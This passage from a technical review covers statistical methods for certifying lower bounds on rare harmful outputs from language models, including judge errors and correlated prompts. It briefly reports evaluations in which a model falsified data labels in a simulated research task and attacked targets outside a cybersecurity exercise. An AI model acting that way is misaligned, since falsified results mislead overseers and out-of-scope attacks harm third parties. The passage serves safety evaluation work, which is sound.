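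The method also extends to a population of prompts. It takes 300 random prompts, counts those with a proven harm rate above 10%, and applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to the count. Prompts that the search leaves undecided count as safe, so the lower end of the interval is a certified lower bound on the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.1. For leaks of private email addresses, the bound was at least 42% for all five models. For toxic text, it ranged from 14% to 90%. The two-moment bounds apply to the same quantity, but this method doesn't require the mean or variance.

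These figures are high because the prompts were designed to provoke harm. The replies were also at most 32 tokens long, and longer ones would make the tree much larger. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the method of Nazeri and colleagues with a similar computing budget. It certified fewer prompts than their own method in every comparison, and the widest gap was 20 out of 50 against 47. But a 10% threshold favours a search that starts with the most probable replies, as theirs does. For toxic text, their program stops exploring branches with a probability below 0.001, so it could easily miss a harm rate of one in a million.

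### Rare events across many inputs

Importance sampling can change the inputs instead of the replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top choice. The comparison used three small models and events with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The reference values came from about four billion random inputs per input distribution.

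Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that triggered them. An older method that extrapolates from the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose breaking the rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. Their method had less bias than the older one, but its errors varied more from token to token.

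The new method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and the older one did best when underestimates were penalized much more. For a developer who wants a lower bound, overestimates matter more, because they could make the bound false. The main comparisons don't include a penalty that counts overestimates more heavily.

Another option is to blend the original model with an unsafe variant in several proportions and extrapolate. If the harm rate falls from 10% to 1% as the original's share rises from 50% to 75%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 0.1% for the original alone. This avoids large weights, but the estimate again depends on the assumed shape of a curve. In the earlier example, the trend would mostly reflect direct replies and could miss the hedged ones.

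### Access, coverage and the judge

Most of these methods need more access than an ordinary user of a commercial model has:

| Method | Access needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights, and token probabilities from both models | One prompt at a time |
| Copying promising replies (Liu and colleagues) | Control over unfinished replies, and activations for the best versions | One prompt at a time |
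| Search guided by activations (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities and activations | One prompt at a time |
| Search by probability (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Token probabilities | One prompt, or a population if repeated on random prompts |
| Splitting into likelier steps (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations | A distribution of inputs, but only one output token |

The first four methods also need a reliable judge, and importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, a harmless reply has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one such reply among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.002, twenty times the true harm rate. Missing one direct harmful reply lowers the estimate by only 0.0000001. A developer who can check only a few replies by hand should therefore start with the flagged replies with the largest weights.

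## Whether the mean and variance can be estimated well enough

The Paley–Zygmund bound and its Cantelli form hold for the true mean and variance of the harm rate. A developer has only estimates from a limited number of outputs, labeled by an imperfect judge. The obvious estimate of the variance is too large on average. A corrected estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one test. The judge's mistakes can also make the bound false, no matter how large the test is.

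### How sampling noise inflates the variance

Suppose a developer samples m outputs for each prompt and k of them are harmful. The observed rate k/m is the natural estimate of the prompt's harm rate Q, so the variance of k/m across prompts looks like a natural estimate of σ². But k/m also varies by chance. For a prompt with harm rate Q, its variance is Q(1 − Q)/m. The average of Q(1 − Q) over prompts is μ − m₂, so

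**variance of k/m = σ² + (μ − m₂)/m.**

In the running example, where 10% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.1 and the rest have a rate of 0, estimating each rate from ten samples adds (0.01 − 0.001)/10 = 0.0009 to the variance, doubling it from 0.0009 to 0.0018. The Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 then falls from 10% to 0.0001/0.0019, or 5.3%.

| Samples per prompt | Variance of k/m | Bound at θ = 0 |
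|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.0018 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.00099 | 9.2% |
| True variance | 0.0009 | 10% |

Testing more prompts doesn't remove this error, because every prompt adds the same noise on average. Wang (2025) showed this in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with 500 maths questions, using 1,000 answers per question from each of two models as the reference. With 2,000 resampled questions but only five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of how much the models' score difference varied between questions was still off by about 70%.

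The noise matters more when harm is rarer. If the harmful prompts in the running example had a harm rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a developer would need about 1,100 samples per prompt to reduce the noise to the size of the true variance.

Overstating the variance only weakens the Cantelli form, but it can make the companion bound for thresholds above the mean false. With ten samples per prompt, the uncorrected second moment is 0.0019, and the companion bound then implies that at least 0.05% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.15 or more, even though no prompt has a rate above 0.1.

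*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) uses the uncorrected variance to put a confidence interval around a benchmark score. Its formula also adds the sampling noise separately, so it counts the noise twice. With the paper's 50 samples per prompt, this would make the interval in the running example only about 8% too wide. The error would be larger with two or three samples per prompt.

### Estimating the second moment from pairs

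The developer can avoid the extra noise by estimating m₂ from pairs of different outputs to the same prompt. Among m outputs there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and k(k − 1) of them consist of two harmful outputs. Each pair is harmful with probability Q², so

**estimate of Q² for one prompt = k(k − 1)/(m(m − 1)),**

and the average over prompts is an unbiased estimate of m₂. If three of ten outputs are harmful, the estimate is 6/90, or 0.067. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.09, which is higher because it also pairs each harmful output with itself.

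In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use the same method for higher moments, with triples of samples for the third moment and so on. They also point out that t samples per prompt carry no information beyond the first t moments. Estimating m₂ therefore takes at least two samples per prompt.

Their example is a large collection of coins, each flipped twice, which is enough to learn a good deal about the collection even though it reveals little about any one coin. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side, then nearly all the coins must be fair. The average shows that the coins are balanced overall, and any real variation between them would produce more double heads and double tails.

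If the total number of outputs is fixed, taking more samples per prompt means using fewer prompts. The table gives the standard errors in the running example, as percentages of the true values, for different ways of dividing 10,000 outputs among prompts.

| Prompts × samples per prompt | Error in μ | Error in m₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 10% | no estimate possible |
| 5,000 × 2 | 10% | 45% |
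| 1,000 × 10 | 13% | 25% |
| 500 × 20 | 16% | 25% |
| 100 × 100 | 31% | 36% |

Ten samples per prompt is a good compromise here. If the harmful prompts had lower harm rates, the developer would need more samples per prompt to see any of them produce two harmful outputs.

### When no prompt fails twice

With 1,000 prompts and two samples each, the developer can expect only one prompt to produce two harmful outputs. The chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If none does, the estimate of m₂ is zero, and the plug-in Paley–Zygmund bound divides by zero. The Cantelli form also fails in this case. If 20 of the 2,000 outputs are harmful, the estimated variance is 0 − 0.01² = −0.0001, and the formula at θ = 0.5 gives a share of −33%.

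The plug-in bound can also be false when a test does produce a double failure. Only 10% of prompts have a nonzero harm rate. With one double failure and 20 harmful outputs, the plug-in bound at θ = 0 is 10%, which is correct. With one double failure and 25 harmful outputs, it is 0.0125²/0.001, or 15.6%, which is too high. The bound exceeds 10% in about 17% of tests and breaks down in another 37%.

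With ten samples per prompt, a breakdown is very unlikely, but the plug-in bound at θ = 0 would still be too high in roughly half of tests. Unbiased estimates of the moments therefore do not guarantee a lower bound, and the developer also has to allow for the error in those estimates.

### Certifying the bound

For a fixed threshold t below the mean, the Cantelli form rises with μ and falls with m₂. A developer can therefore replace μ with a lower confidence limit L and m₂ with an upper confidence limit M:

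**P(Q > t) ≥ (L − t)²/(M − 2tL + t²), if L is above t.**

To certify the result with 95% confidence, the developer can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that either is wrong is then at most 5%, even though both come from the same data. If both limits are right, the bound holds for every threshold t at once, so the developer can choose t after seeing the results. The companion bound needs the opposite limits, a lower one for m₂ and an upper one for μ.

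Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest limit for the average of independent quantities between 0 and 1. With N prompts, the true average is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) below the observed one, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.025, this margin is 0.043. The mean in the running example is only 0.01, so the lower limit is negative and therefore uninformative. The developer would need more than 18,000 prompts to get a positive limit.

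Hoeffding's margin is large because it allows for the largest variance possible. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a margin that uses the observed variance V:

**margin = √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).**

Here V is the variance of the observed rates, including noise, because that noise also affects the estimated mean. With ten samples per prompt, V is about 0.0018, so the margin is about 0.014 for 1,000 prompts and 0.0023 for 10,000. The smaller test still gives no positive lower limit for μ, while the larger one gives a limit of 0.0077.

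Most of the margin at 1,000 prompts comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on the variance. An upper limit on m₂ needs some allowance of this kind. If 0.37% of prompts always produce harm, a sample of 1,000 has about a 2.5% chance of missing them all. An upper limit on m₂ that holds for every population therefore cannot be much below 0.0037, or 3.7/N in general.

Estimating the mean and variance well enough is a serious problem when harm is rare. The reverse Markov inequality already shows that the share of prompts with a nonzero harm rate is at least the mean harm rate, μ. The measured second moment improves on that bound only if its upper limit is below μ, which takes more than about 3.7/μ prompts, each sampled at least twice. That is 370 prompts for a mean of 0.01 and 3.7 million for a mean of one in a million.

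### Tighter limits from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get much tighter limits by treating the calculation as a betting game. To test whether the mean could be as low as c, a developer starts with one unit of imaginary money. After each prompt, the developer multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − c), where X is the observed harm rate and λ is the size of the bet. If the mean is c, the expected total stays at one unit, so by Markov's inequality the chance of finishing with 40 units or more is at most 2.5%. A developer who finishes with at least 40 units therefore rejects c as too low. The lower limit is the smallest c that is not rejected.

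In the running example with 1,000 prompts and ten samples each, a fixed bet of λ = 2.5 gives a lower limit of 0.0068 for μ if the results match their expected frequencies. Betting in the other direction on the pair estimates gives an upper limit of 0.0047 for m₂. Together, the two limits give a lower bound of about 1% on the share of prompts with a nonzero harm rate.

With two samples per prompt, there is also a simple method, which is to use Clopper–Pearson limits for μ and m₂. The number of prompts whose first output is harmful is binomial with probability μ, and the number whose outputs are both harmful is binomial with probability m₂. With 10,000 prompts, the expected counts of 100 and 10 give a lower limit of 0.0081 for μ and an upper limit of 0.0018 for m₂.

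The table compares these methods on the running example. Each row assumes that the test results match their expected frequencies.

| Method | Prompts × samples | Certified share above 0 | Above 0.001 | Above 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,000 × 10 | none | none | none |
| Betting | 1,000 × 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10,000 × 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
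| Clopper–Pearson | 10,000 × 2 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Betting | 10,000 × 10 | 5.6% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| True moments, no sampling error | – | 10% | 8.3% | 2.7% |

Clopper–Pearson does better than empirical Bernstein while using a fifth as many outputs. But even the best method does poorly compared with directly counting the prompts that fail at least twice, which certified that at least 1.6% of prompts have harm rates above 0.005, using only 1,000 prompts and ten samples each. All of these limits require prompts to be drawn independently, so clusters of similar prompts can make them invalid.

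Estimation error weakens the companion bound even more. Ten double failures among 10,000 prompts give a lower limit of 0.00048 for m₂, and 100 harmful first outputs give an upper limit of 0.012 for μ. At a threshold of 0.02, the bound computed from these limits certifies a share of about 0.02%. The true moments would give 0.08%, and the true share is 10%.

The betting calculation above uses a bet chosen in advance to suit the example. A developer who doesn't know what results to expect can adjust the bet as they arrive, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, recalculate the bet from the number of observations left and the money still needed, and stop betting once they reach the target. They prove that this kind of adjustment never widens an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, their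 intervals were close to the best possible binomial ones. In one simulation, the ordinary t-test's intervals were shorter than theirs but contained the true mean noticeably less often than claimed.

If a developer stops testing as soon as the bound looks good enough, an ordinary confidence limit may not be valid, because repeated checks give it more chances to be wrong. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also provide confidence sequences, which remain valid at every point in a test. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives an explicit formula for confidence sequences that adapt to the unknown variance.

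Other work limits the variance directly. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, improve on an earlier limit from Maurer and Pontil by estimating how much the squared deviations vary. In the running example with 10,000 prompts and ten samples each, their upper limit on the variance is about 0.0026, compared with 0.0048 from Maurer and Pontil's formula.

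Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also show that limiting the mean and second moment separately is less precise than limiting the variance directly. For the Cantelli form, however, the separate limits work better here, because the variance limit of 0.0026 applies to the observed rates, which include sampling noise. The pair estimates remove that noise and give an upper limit of 0.0014 for m₂. Limiting the variance directly also helps little when the mean is close to zero. For the observed rates in this example, it would narrow the main part of the margin by only about 7%.

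### Certified limits for a single prompt

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply certified limits to a language model's replies, but only for one prompt at a time. They score each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity or for how much it reveals of something the model should have forgotten. From the observed distribution of scores, they calculate lower and upper limits on the mean and an upper limit on the standard deviation, without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

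σ measures differences between prompts, not the spread of scores among replies to one prompt. If the score is a yes-or-no harm label, the standard deviation for one prompt is √(Q(1 − Q)), so it adds no information beyond Q. With graded scores it does add information, and a developer could use it in the Cantelli form. For example, if the mean score for a prompt is at least 0.3 and the standard deviation is at most 0.2, at least half of the replies to that prompt score above 0.1.

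Scholten and colleagues base the limits on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far the observed distribution can be from the true one. With 1,024 replies, as in several of their experiments, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.042, which is too wide for rare harm. If none of the replies is harmful, the upper limit on the mean is about 0.042, while the Clopper–Pearson limit, which they recommend for yes-or-no labels, is 0.003.

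They tested a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Greedy decoding suggested that the training had worked, but repeated sampling still produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. (An upper limit above 10% does not prove that the chance itself is that high.)

Scholten and colleagues propose a simpler score for use during development, the sample mean plus twice the sample standard deviation. It has no confidence guarantee, and they recommend the certified limits for final evaluations. They acknowledge that their method covers only fixed prompts. To draw conclusions about a population of prompts, a developer could apply the same limits to one observed rate per prompt, but with 1,000 prompts the margin would again be about 0.043, more than four times the mean in the running example.

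### When the judge's mistakes look like widespread harm

Suppose a model never produces harmful output, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the model's replies to every prompt. The measured mean is 0.01, and the measured variance, after correction for sampling noise, is close to zero. The Cantelli form then gives a lower bound of nearly 1 on the share of prompts with a harm rate above 0.005, although the true share is zero.

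A larger test makes the false result look stronger. With ten samples per prompt, betting limits would certify a nonzero harm rate for about 18% of prompts in a test of 10,000, and for over 90% in a test of a million. The confidence limits are valid for how often the judge flags replies, not for how often the model produces harm.

Counting failures has the same weakness. The two-moment bound is especially vulnerable to it because the bound uses low variance as evidence that harm is widespread, and a constant error raises the mean but not the variance.

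Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the chance that it flags a harmless reply, and let s be its sensitivity, the chance that it flags a harmful one. A prompt with harm rate Q has a measured rate of

**R = f(1 − Q) + sQ = f + (s − f)Q.**

If f and s are the same for every prompt and s is greater than f, the developer can solve for Q and correct both moments:

- μ = (mean of R − f)/(s − f);
- σ² = (variance of R)/(s − f)².

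The first formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The second follows because adding a constant to R does not change its variance, and multiplying Q by s − f multiplies the variance by (s − f)².

In the running example, a judge with f = 0.01 and s = 0.9 gives a measured mean of 0.0189 and a measured variance of 0.00071. Without correction, the Cantelli form gives a lower bound of 21% on the share of prompts with a harm rate above 0.005, more than twice the true share of 10%. The two formulas recover the true mean of 0.01 and the true variance of 0.0009, which returns the bound to 2.7%.

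### How well the judge's error rates must be known

A developer usually estimates f and s from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected mean that allows for errors in both the test and the calibration. Enlarging the test removes only the test errors. In one of the paper's examples, the judge wrongly flags 30% of negative cases and misses 10% of positive ones. Even with an unlimited test, about 200 human labels are needed to get an interval shorter than 0.1.

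Rare harm requires far more labels. With f = 0.01, s = 0.9 and a true mean of 0.01, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.0035 from 1,000 labelled harmless replies, which is about a third of the mean. With 100, the standard error is larger than the mean. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of labels, the developer should label about 33 harmless replies for every harmful one, because an error in f matters much more than an error in s when nearly all replies are harmless.

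*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The judge wrongly matched three of 94 pairs, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.7% to 9% for its error rate. A harm judge with the same calibration data could not support a bound for a model with a measured harm rate of 1.9%, because the judge's errors could account for that entire rate.

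The correction can also magnify errors, because it divides by s − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this difference is small. If a judge catches 30% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, dividing by the difference of 0.2 makes every error in the measured mean five times as large.

Lee and colleagues also compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average using its errors on the labelled replies. Prediction-powered inference can have a smaller variance, but they show that it can be biased when the calibration set differs from the test set. Here, a random calibration set would contain very few harmful replies, so a developer would probably add more on purpose, which would make the two sets differ. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case,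 as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

### When the judge's errors vary

In practice, the judge's error rates may not stay the same. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found that a judge's error rate was 2.3% on recommendations from the MovieLens catalogue, 7.5% on Yelp and 21.8% on Amazon. For MovieLens, the correction relied on only three labelled examples of one class, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* raises the same concern about reusing an old calibration for a new model, which assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both models.

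Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies to medical questions, which make up 10% of prompts, and makes no other mistakes. A completely harmless model would then produce the same measured rates as the running example. Correcting with the average false-positive rate of 1% brings the mean to zero, so the Cantelli form no longer gives a positive bound, but the variance is still 0.0009. Someone using the companion bound would treat this variance as evidence of dangerous prompts and wrongly conclude that about 0.09% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.05 or more.

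For the Cantelli form, a developer can allow for varying errors by raising the threshold. If the judge's false-positive rate is at most F on every prompt, a measured rate above F + (1 − F)t means that the true harm rate is above t. The developer doesn't need to know the sensitivity, because missed harm only lowers the measured rate. In the running example, with F = 0.01, a sensitivity of 0.9 and t = 0.005, the raised threshold is 0.01495. Applying the Cantelli form to the measured moments at that threshold gives a lower bound of 2.1%, compared with 2.7% for a perfect judge.

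This only works if the measured mean is above F. It also requires a limit that holds for the worst prompts, but an ordinary calibration set gives only an average. A developer could calibrate separately for medical questions, code and other categories, but could still miss a smaller group of prompts on which the judge does badly.

A more dependable solution is to have people check every reply the judge flags and count only the confirmed ones. Missed harm can then only lower a prompt's measured rate, so the Cantelli form and the companion bound both remain valid. In a test of 1,000 prompts with ten samples each, a judge with f = 0.01 and s = 0.9 would flag about 189 replies, of which 90 would be harmful. Checking these is much less work than labelling thousands of replies for calibration.

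As harm gets rarer, people have to check more false alarms for each harmful reply. In the earlier example, where the harm rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, they would have to check about 1,000. They could wrongly confirm only well under one in a thousand of these false alarms, or many of the confirmed failures would still be mistakes.

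## What dependence between prompts, seeds and samples does to the bound

The Paley–Zygmund bound and its Cantelli form don't assume independent samples, but the confidence limits on the mean and variance require independent prompts. Independence also matters when the developer estimates risk for a whole deployment rather than one prompt, because the chance that at least one of many outputs is harmful depends heavily on how correlated the outputs are.

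### At least one harmful output

In the running example, where a tenth of prompts have a harm rate of 0.1, a single output has a 1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful output among n depends on where the outputs come from:

- **Fresh prompts.** Each output answers a new, independent prompt, so the chance is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, whatever the variance.
- **One prompt.** The developer picks one prompt at random and samples it n times.
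- **A shared cause.** Each output answers a new prompt, but all of them run under one system prompt. Suppose that 10% of system prompts give every user's prompt a harm rate of 0.1 and the others prevent harm completely.

| Number of outputs | Fresh prompts | One prompt | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

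If a single draw of the system prompt sets the harm rate for every output, and that rate is zero 90% of the time, then the chance of at least one harmful output never exceeds 10%, however many samples are drawn. Sampling new prompts raises that chance no more than repeating the old one.

The lower chance isn't reassuring, because the average amount of harm is the same in every column. A thousand outputs contain ten harmful ones on average, but when the harm has a shared cause, any given thousand contains either about 100 harmful outputs or none.

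The 10% ceiling also depends on the safe system prompts having a harm rate of exactly zero. If their harm rate were 10⁻⁹, a million outputs would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the 10%. But on a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, the chance of at least one harmful output in a day would be about 93%.

The lower limit for repeated tries given earlier covers outputs to one prompt. Applying the Paley–Zygmund bound to a count gives a slightly weaker limit, but the method extends to any mixture of prompts. Let X be the number of harmful outputs among k outputs to one random prompt. Its average is kμ. X² is the number of ordered pairs of harmful outputs, including each output paired with itself, so its average is kμ + k(k − 1)m₂. Setting θ = 0 gives

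**P(X > 0) ≥ kμ/(1 + (k − 1)m₂/μ).**

In the running example, m₂/μ is 0.1, so for k = 100 the bound is 1/(1 + 9.9), or 9.2%. As k grows, the bound approaches but never exceeds μ²/m₂ = 10%, the original bound on the share of prompts with a nonzero harm rate.

Sampling more independent prompts can raise the bound much further than taking more outputs from one prompt. If the developer takes 100 outputs from each of fifty independent prompts, each prompt has at most a 90.8% chance of producing no harm. The probability that none of the fifty produces harm is at most 0.908⁵⁰, or 0.8%, so the chance of at least one harmful output is at least 99.2%. If all 5,000 outputs came from a single prompt, the lower bound would be just under 10%.

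OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the model through the same simulated research task 10,000 times. The model falsified data labels in 17 runs. If the runs were independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that task's harm rate is 0.10% to 0.27%. This is precise for such a rare behaviour, but one task gives no estimate of the variance between tasks, so a developer can't use the 10,000 runs to bound how many other tasks would provoke the same falsification.

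### The Chung–Erdős inequality

Outputs in a real deployment are neither fully independent nor all from one prompt. Users resend prompts, companies reuse system prompts, and popular questions arrive in many wordings. Kai Lai Chung and Paul Erdős published an inequality in 1952 that allows any pattern of dependence, as long as the probabilities for pairs of events are known. For events A₁ to Aₙ,

**P(at least one Aᵢ happens) ≥ (Σᵢ P(Aᵢ))² / Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ and Aⱼ),**

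where the double sum includes the pairs with i = j. The proof applies the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 to the number of events that happen, just as in the calculation for X.

Here Aᵢ is the event that output i is harmful. Suppose each output has a probability μ of being harmful, and let c be the average probability, over all pairs of different outputs, that both are harmful. The inequality then becomes

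**P(at least one harmful output) ≥ nμ/(1 + (n − 1)c/μ).**

With independent outputs, c equals μ². In the running example, the bound is then 50% for 100 outputs and 91% for 1,000. The exact chance for 100 outputs is 63%. With the shared system prompt, c is 0.001, ten times as high, and the bound levels off at μ²/c = 10% as the number of outputs grows.

This limit applies to the guarantee, but the true chance may be higher. Suppose half of all system prompts give a harm rate of 0.7% and the other half 1.3%. Then c is 0.000109 and the bound never exceeds 92%, even though a large enough sample of outputs would almost certainly include a harmful one under either kind of system prompt. A developer who knows only the pair probabilities can't distinguish this case from one in which 8% of system prompts prevent harm completely.

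A bound that uses only pairs is also weaker than necessary when the developer knows that the prompts are fully independent. For 50 prompts with 100 outputs each, the probabilities of the 5,000 events sum to 50. In the double sum, outputs paired with themselves contribute 50 in total, different outputs to the same prompt contribute 495, and outputs to different prompts contribute 2,450. The bound is therefore 2,500/2,995, or 83%, whereas independence between prompts gives 99.2%.

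### Shared causes in a test

A small change in shared instructions can greatly change the harm rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Another 10,000 runs with one wording would make the estimated rate for that wording more precise, but would not help estimate the rate for the other.

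In the shared-cause example, suppose the developer samples 1,000 outputs under one random system prompt. Nine times out of ten there are no failures, and the 95% interval for the mean harm rate is 0% to 0.37%. One time in ten there are about 100 failures, and the interval is 8% to 12%. The true mean over system prompts is 1%, which neither interval contains. Sampling more outputs under the same system prompt would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

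Whether this matters depends on what the developer plans to deploy. If the product will always use the tested system prompt, the interval describes the right quantity, because the shared cause stays fixed. But if other companies will write their own, the developer has effectively tested one case. Testing 29 random system prompts would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the dangerous 10%, even with a modest number of outputs under each.

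The developer can then apply the two-moment bound to system prompts. Q becomes the harm rate under one system prompt, averaged over users' prompts. The developer can estimate its second moment from pairs of outputs to different users' prompts under the same system prompt. The bound then gives a minimum share of system prompts whose harm rate exceeds a threshold. The relevant sample size is the number of independent system prompts, regardless of how many outputs the developer takes from each.

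### Prompts, decoding seeds and training seeds

A training seed determines the random choices made while building the model, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, whereas a decoding seed affects only the reply. Changing the training seed produces a different model, which may have different harm rates on the same prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into the same two parts as the label variance, differences between prompts and decoding noise. Training seeds add a third. Suppose that half of a developer's possible training runs produce a harmless model, and the other half produce one with a harm rate of 0.1 on 20% of prompts. Averaged over runs and prompts, μ is 0.01 and m₂ is 0.001, exactly as in the running example. The variance of a single label splits as follows:

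| Source of variance | Amount |
|---|---|
| Decoding seeds, for a given model and prompt | 0.0090 |
| Prompts, for a given model | 0.0008 |
| Training seeds | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0099 |

If the developer pools the variation across training runs and prompts, σ² is 0.0009 and the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 is 10%. This bound holds for the share of random combinations of a training run and a prompt that have a nonzero harm rate. But the developer releases one model, and either 0% or 20% of its prompts have a nonzero harm rate, so the pooled bound is false if the released model is the harmless one.

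Variance across training runs describes models that the developer might have trained, so it's useful for choosing between training methods or predicting how a future run might turn out. For a model that already exists, the developer should hold the training seed fixed and estimate both moments from that model's outputs. For a model from the bad half of the runs, the moments would be μ = 0.02 and m₂ = 0.002, which give the correct share of 20%.

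Decoding variance is easier to reduce, because the developer can sample the same prompt repeatedly. In Miller's example benchmark, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the decoding variance is twice the variance between questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one therefore halves the variance of the average score, and unlimited answers would remove only two-thirds of it. In the running example, decoding variance is ten times the variance between prompts. With the same number of prompts, sampling ten outputs per prompt instead of one would reduce the variance of the estimated mean by 82%, and unlimited outputs by 91%.

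Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. At temperature 0, a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time can become one it always gets right, and a question it answers correctly 40% of the time can become one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions. The bigger problem for rare harm is that sampling at temperature 0 can miss it altogether.

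Reusing a decoding seed causes a different error. If the software is deterministic and the developer samples a prompt twice with the same seed, the second output is a copy of the first. Every harmful output then counts as a double failure, and the estimate of m₂ rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Like using the label variance in place of σ², this weakens the Paley–Zygmund bound and can make the companion bound false. A cache that returns stored replies would have the same effect.

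### Clustered prompts

Suppose a developer tests ten wordings of each of 100 random templates, taking ten outputs for each of the 1,000 prompts. Assume that all wordings of a template have the same harm rate and that, as in the running example, a tenth of templates in the population have a rate of 0.1.

The estimates of μ and m₂ are still right on average, but they vary more from test to test. The observed rates have a variance of 0.0018, of which 0.0009 comes from differences between templates, so the correlation, ρ, between two wordings of the same template is 0.5. With groups of ten, Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts give as much information about the mean as 182 independent ones. The standard error of the estimate of μ rises from 13% to 31% of the true value, the same as for 100 independent prompts with 100 outputs each. If a developer ignored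 the templates, their 95% intervals would contain the true mean only about 60% of the time.

Miller's clustered standard error avoids the need to choose a value for ρ. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds the products of deviations within each group:

**(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),**

where sᵢ is the score on prompt i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over ordered pairs of different prompts in the same group. If scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

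Miller calculated the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The questions therefore gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones, and a 95% interval based on the ordinary error would contain the true mean only about half the time. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage. The correction varies so much that a developer has to calculate it for each test.

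*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes clustered standard errors from a table of individual results. The paper attributes the threefold difference to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figures come from different questions about the same passage. Both kinds of dependence can make an ordinary standard error too small.

When harm is rare, the clustered error has the same weakness as the textbook interval, because it equals zero if no prompt fails. A developer who needs a certified bound can average the results for each template and apply the betting limits to those averages, which are independent and lie between 0 and 1. But a test with 100 templates then has only 100 independent averages, even if it contains 100,000 wordings. In the running example, a certified second moment helps only once there are 370 independent prompts.

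Counting the templates that produce any harmful output works better here. Each dangerous template gets 100 outputs, so at least one of them is almost certainly harmful. If ten of the 100 templates produce a harmful output, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of templates that can produce harm is 4.9%.

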